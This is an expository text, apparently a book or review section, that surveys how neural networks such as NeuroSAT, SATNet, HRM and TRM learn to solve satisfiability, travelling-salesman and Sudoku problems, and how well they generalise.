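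The two formulas in a pair have opposite labels but the same number of variables and clauses, and the same clause lengths. Exactly half of the formulas therefore have each label, and none of these counts helps to predict it. With 40 variables, a formula has nearly 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two formulas in a pair differ in only one literal. A recurrent network that Selsam and colleagues tried on the same task never exceeded 50 percent accuracy, even on its training set.

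NeuroSAT has a node for every clause and every literal, with separate nodes for x and "not x". In each round, every clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector. Every literal then updates its vector using the sum of messages from the clauses that contain it, along with the vector of its negation. After the last round, each literal's vector gives a score, and the average score determines the answer. Like other graph networks, NeuroSAT accepts inputs of any size and can run for any number of rounds. Selsam and colleagues trained it with 26 rounds on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

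NeuroSAT correctly classified 85 percent of new formulas with 40 variables. It recognised 96 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73 percent of the satisfiable ones. At first, nearly all the literals' scores indicated a weak "no". They stayed that way indefinitely on unsatisfiable formulas, but on many satisfiable ones they switched to a strong "yes" over a few rounds.

At the same moment, the literals' vectors separated into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and the others to false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments satisfied the formula in 70 percent of all satisfiable cases, which is almost every case where the network answered yes. The network had evidently learned to search for solutions, although its labels never contained one. This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn a procedure from one bit of supervision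 per instance.

However, the procedure is not a complete algorithm, even for formulas of the training size. It answers "no" for more than a quarter of satisfiable formulas. A "no" means only that the search hasn't found a satisfying assignment yet. When the procedure answers "yes", it also gives an assignment that anyone can check.

The network solved under 10 percent of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when run for 26 rounds, and 25 percent when run for four times as many. It thus passes the length-shift test in a limited sense, because extra rounds help, but its success rate still falls as formulas grow.

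Selsam and colleagues also translated four graph problems into formulas, including colouring a graph and finding a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. With 512 rounds, NeuroSAT solved 85 percent of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas. Survey propagation, a hand-designed message-passing method, solved none of them on its own. The graphs averaged only ten nodes, and a ten-node graph has at most 252 groups of any given size to check. But the network received only the clauses, which looked very different from its training formulas, so this is good evidence that its search isn't limited to formulas from one generator.

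What the network learned depended heavily on the training data. In a further experiment, Selsam and colleagues trained the same design on formulas whose unsatisfiable versions all contained one of three small planted contradictions. The network reached 100 percent accuracy, higher than in the earlier experiment, but apparently by using a less general rule, which was to recognise the contradictions. The researchers found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

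### Learned solvers against conventional ones

Conventional solvers have handled practical formulas with millions of variables. Selsam and colleagues conceded that NeuroSAT was "vastly less reliable" than these solvers and that they saw no obvious way to overtake them. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues later found, in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), that their graph networks behave much like a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A relaxation lets each variable take values between true and false, and adjusts them gradually to reduce the number of violated clauses. It can get stuck where a few clauses are still violated but no small change helps. It also cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, which fits NeuroSAT's behaviour.

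The gap between neural networks and conventional methods remained in 2026. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) compared graph neural networks with classical algorithms on random satisfiability and graph-colouring problems. The networks did about as well as the classical algorithms with three variables per clause or three colours, but much worse with four variables per clause or five colours. Their performance also declined as instances grew, even though the number of rounds increased in proportion to instance size, while the classical algorithms' performance remained stable.

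A network can also assist a conventional solver instead of replacing it. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) distinguishes stand-alone neural solvers from networks that guide a conventional solver's search. *GraphBench* (2025) includes the related tasks of predicting how long a solver will take on a formula and choosing the best solver for it. A mistake by the network wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong answer, because the solver's guarantees still hold. This may well be the most practical use of learning for satisfiability, but it doesn't require the network to learn a satisfiability algorithm.

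### Tours just above and below the optimum

In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018) applied paired instances to the travelling salesman problem. In the decision version, the network gets the distances between cities and a target length, and has to decide whether any tour of all the cities is no longer than the target. To make each pair, they placed 20 to 40 cities at random in a square and used a solver to find the length of the shortest tour. One instance had a target 2 percent above this length, so the answer was yes, and the other had a target 2 percent below it, so the answer was no.

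The researchers trained a graph network that passes messages between cities and the connections between them for 32 rounds. They then tested it with other gaps between the target and the optimum, and on two other kinds of distances. "Random metric" distances come from random numbers, adjusted so that a detour through another city is never shorter than going directly. "Random" distances lack this adjustment. The accuracies, in percent, were:

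| Distances | 1% gap | 2% gap | 5% gap | 10% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a square | 66 | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| Random metric | 57 | 64 | 82 | 96 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Always giving the same answer would score 50 percent, so the network learned nothing that helps with unadjusted random distances.

The network could get the scores in the other two rows by estimating the length of the shortest tour, with a normally distributed error, and answering yes if the target is above its estimate. If the error had a standard deviation of 2.4 percent, the network would be right 66, 80, 98 and 100 percent of the time at the four gaps, exactly as in the first row. A standard deviation of 5.6 percent reproduces the second row to within a point. This doesn't prove that the network works this way, only that it could get such scores without finding a tour. Prates and colleagues used the network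 to estimate tour lengths by varying the target until the answer changed, and the estimates were off by 1.5 percent on average.

The same account fits the results on larger instances. At a gap of 2 percent, accuracy fell to 50 percent at around 75 cities, but at a gap of 10 percent it stayed above 95 percent for the largest instances tested. An estimate about 6 percent too low would produce both results, because the network would answer yes to both questions in a 2 percent pair but get most 10 percent pairs right. Prates and colleagues found that the network became more likely to answer yes as the number of cities grew. On nine standard benchmark instances with 16 to 105 cities, its estimates were too low in eight cases, by 2 to 27 percent.

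They also report that the network outperformed two heuristics in recognising when a short enough tour exists. But the heuristics answered yes only after finding such a tour, so their yes answers were always correct. The network could answer yes without finding a tour, and it couldn't produce one to support its answer.

### Changing an instance without changing its label

Tests on instances from the training generator can miss instances on which a network fails. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues looked for such failures in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) by changing instances in ways that keep the correct answer known. Part of their motivation was a theorem that no fast generator can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its correct label.

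For a satisfiable formula with a known solution, the changes may add or remove any literals, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. If the solution sets y to true and x and z to false, the clause "x or y or z" can lose x and z but must keep y. The solution still satisfies the changed formula, so there is no need to run a solver. For an unsatisfiable formula, the changes may add clauses or remove literals, which only makes clauses harder to satisfy.

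Most random changes like these would be harmless, so Geisler and colleagues searched for damaging ones. They treated the presence of each literal as a number between 0 and 1, used gradients to find the changes that most increased NeuroSAT's loss, and converted the result back into an ordinary formula. In the main tests, they changed up to 5 percent of the literals, or added 25 percent more clauses to an unsatisfiable formula. They also trained NeuroSAT for ten more passes over data that included some changed formulas. The table gives NeuroSAT's accuracy in percent before and after this extra training.

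| Variables | Test formulas | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | Unchanged | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 | Random changes | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| 10–40 | Damaging changes | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 | Unchanged | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 | Random changes | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| 50–100 | Damaging changes | 39.4 | 44.4 |

The changes preserve the labels, so always answering no would still score 50 percent in every row. On damaging changes, NeuroSAT did no better than this rule at the smaller size and worse at the larger size. It was weakest on satisfiable formulas, where changing 0.2 percent of the literals was enough to make it misclassify more than half.

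Extra training on changed formulas helped only slightly. It also raised accuracy on formulas with 100 to 300 variables from 64.4 to 67.0 percent, but accuracy fell on one of two outside benchmarks. Training on 10 percent more ordinary random formulas had almost no effect, so the changed formulas were at least more useful.

Geisler and colleagues suggest that NeuroSAT may have learned an easier sub-problem, relied on misleading features, or lacked the capacity for the full task. Alternatively, the changes may have made the search itself harder, since removing literals can eliminate other solutions. In that case, NeuroSAT might still be performing a real search that works only when solutions are easy to reach. Either way, conventional solvers handle formulas of this size easily, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that NeuroSAT learned a general algorithm.

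For tours, the researchers added cities. Suppose a new city $Z$ goes between two neighbouring cities $P$ and $Q$ on the shortest tour. This lengthens the tour by

$$d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) - d(P,Q).$$

The extended tour is optimal if no other pair of cities would give an equal or smaller detour, because any tour through all the cities consists of a tour through the old ones plus a detour to $Z$, and both parts are then as short as possible. Adding five cities was enough to make the network of Prates and colleagues answer wrongly in most cases where a short enough tour existed.

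### Sudoku, and labels that leaked

In Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 block of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Some cells are already filled, and a proper puzzle has only one solution, so its label is unambiguous. In *SATNet*, Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) designed a network layer that approximately solves a MaxSAT problem whose clauses are adjustable weights, so gradient descent could learn the rules of Sudoku from examples. After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3 percent of new ones. It succeeded with training on answers alone, but its design already contained a solver and it only had to learn the constraints.

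A second experiment replaced the filled-in digits with images of handwritten ones. An image-recognition network read the digits and passed them to SATNet, and together they reportedly solved 63.2 percent of the puzzles. This seemed to show that a network could learn from completed grids both to read digits and to solve Sudoku, without labels for the images.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training code had in fact provided this information. The loss compared the output with the solution in all 81 cells, including those given in the puzzle. This made no difference in the version with ordinary digits, because SATNet copies the given cells unchanged. In the image version, an error in a given cell meant that the image network had misread a digit, so the loss trained that network on the correct digit for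 every image.

When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy fell to zero on the image puzzles but stayed at 97.6 percent on the ordinary ones. Leaked labels can affect a result even when the test puzzles are new and the scoring is strict. Even with the leak, eight of their ten training runs failed completely.

In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) got SATNet to solve image puzzles without leaked labels by first training the image network on unlabelled images. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports a different design that got 93.5 percent of whole grids correct on SATNet's image data without this pretraining.

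### Recurrent networks trained on 1,000 puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used much harder puzzles. Its Sudoku-Extreme data set contains 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. A fast conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on a recent collection of handmade puzzles.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) keeps a vector for every cell and updates all of them repeatedly with the same weights. It has two parts, one that updates at every step and one that updates only after several steps. A block of such steps is a segment. If $z_i$ is the network's internal state after segment $i$ and $x$ is the puzzle, then

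$$z_{i+1} = F_w(z_i, x).$$

After each segment, the network outputs a completed grid, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that grid and the solution. The next segment starts from the state the previous one reached, but the gradient doesn't run back through earlier segments, which saves a great deal of memory. This is called deep supervision. The target is always the final solution, never an intermediate step, so this still counts as training on answers alone. HRM runs for up to 16 segments per puzzle.

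The researchers also expanded the training set to about a million grids by making 1,000 variants of each puzzle. Swapping digits throughout a grid, or rearranging its rows and columns in certain ways, turns one valid puzzle into another. They made sure that no test puzzle was a variant of a training puzzle.

With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55 percent of the test puzzles, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. The paper's abstract describes nearly perfect performance on Sudoku with that many samples, but those results came from training on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles. An ordinary transformer trained on the full set solved 16.9 percent, so more data alone didn't make up for the lack of recurrence.

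*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network. TRM keeps a current answer $y$ and a working state $z$, updates $z$ six times, and then uses $z$ to update $y$. It repeats this cycle three times in each of 16 supervised steps, so the same two layers run 336 times per puzzle. TRM solved 87.4 percent of the test puzzles with 5 million weights, compared with HRM's 27 million. The table shows how accuracy changed with the design.

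| Design | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5 |
| Attention between cells instead of fixed connections | 74.7 |
| Two layers, with fewer updates | 73.7 |
| One state instead of separate $y$ and $z$ | 71.9 |
| Gradient through only the last updates | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

The biggest gain came from backpropagating through a whole cycle of updates. The fixed connections also helped, and the version of TRM that uses them had the best Sudoku score. But these connections have separate weights for each pair of cells, so this version cannot accept a larger grid and could not be a general algorithm for Sudoku of every size. On 30×30 mazes, it found none of the shortest paths, while the version with attention found 85.3 percent.

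### Which part of the design matters

HRM's two-speed structure, which its designers based on the brain, seems to matter little. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract grid puzzles. In that analysis, deep supervision raised HRM's accuracy on the puzzles from 19 to 39 percent, while replacing the two-speed structure with an ordinary network lowered it only to 35.7 percent. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) also notes that follow-up analyses attribute much of the performance to deep supervision and data augmentation.

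*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found much the same on Sudoku. A recurrent transformer without HRM's two-speed structure solved 51.4 percent of 500 new puzzles, and a similar design solved 48.4 percent. Both scores are close to HRM's 55 percent, but they come from the best of several checkpoints and fell to 25.4 and 9.6 percent with further training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several other studies in which simpler recurrent networks matched HRM.

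The results suggest that repeated updates, deep supervision and augmentation matter most. Repeated updates let a small network carry out a long computation, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do. Augmentation supplies the fact that Sudoku digits are interchangeable, which the network would otherwise have to learn.

### Failures on easy puzzles

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM completed grids with one row or one cell removed. HRM could solve some extremely hard puzzles, but it sometimes failed to fill in a single missing digit. In other cases, it found the solution and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a correct solution on only about 75 percent of these easy puzzles.

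HRM probably failed on easy puzzles because it was trained only on hard ones, so it had little training on nearly finished grids. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the empty cells filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. But the original failure is clear evidence that HRM had not learned a general algorithm even for 9×9 grids, because the grid size and the digits were both familiar.

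Ren and Liu also followed HRM's progress on individual puzzles. The average error over many puzzles fell smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once, much like the sudden change in NeuroSAT's scores. On some puzzles, the network settled permanently on a wrong grid. They interpret these wrong grids as local optima, where the grid breaks relatively few rules but small changes don't improve it.

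They conclude that HRM appears to be guessing instead of reasoning. The sudden drop is weak evidence for this, since a conventional backtracking solver also has no correct grid until the end of its search. The wrong stopping points are more informative, because they suggest a local search that reduces rule violations and can get stuck, like the one Mojžíšek and colleagues describe for satisfiability. A systematic search with backtracking, which Wang and colleagues had thought HRM's intermediate grids resembled, would not settle permanently on a wrong grid.

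If the network is mostly getting stuck, more attempts should help. Ren and Liu raised accuracy to 96.9 percent by combining their improved training data with varied versions of each test puzzle and several trained versions of the network. Several designs from 2026 address the stopping points themselves. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes one that trains a network so that its stable states are solutions, and another that forces it to converge to a single stable state, although convergence alone doesn't make the final grid correct.

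### Larger grids

Sudoku is NP-hard only in its generalised form, in which an $n^2 \times n^2$ grid has blocks of size $n \times n$ and uses $n^2$ symbols. There are finitely many 9×9 puzzles, so NP-hardness doesn't prevent a fixed network from solving all of them quickly. Testing whether a network has learned a procedure for Sudoku of any size therefore requires grids larger than 9×9.

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRM and TRM cannot extrapolate to puzzles of other sizes. One obstacle is that these networks learn a separate vector for each digit, so after training on 9×9 puzzles they have no useful vector for a tenth symbol. Networks that learn a vector for each number have the same difficulty under a value shift.

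Freinschlag and colleagues instead gave all symbols the same starting vector and stored a separate vector for every combination of cell and symbol. Their network alternates between attention across cells and attention across symbols. This design guarantees that swapping two symbols in a puzzle swaps them in the output, so the network doesn't have to learn this from augmented data. It also allows new symbols to be added without new weights.

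After training only on 9×9 puzzles, the network generalised to 4×4, 16×16 and 25×25 grids, and it outperformed the earlier recurrent networks on 9×9 grids. The generalisation is better evidence of a reusable procedure than a higher 9×9 score would be, since a 25×25 grid has almost eight times as many cells and 16 symbols that never appeared in training. The network's design included the symmetry between symbols and the repeated updates, and the network learned the rest of the procedure from the answers. But if P ≠ NP, no network of this kind can solve every puzzle at every size with only polynomially many updates, so its accuracy on hard puzzles must eventually fall as grids grow.
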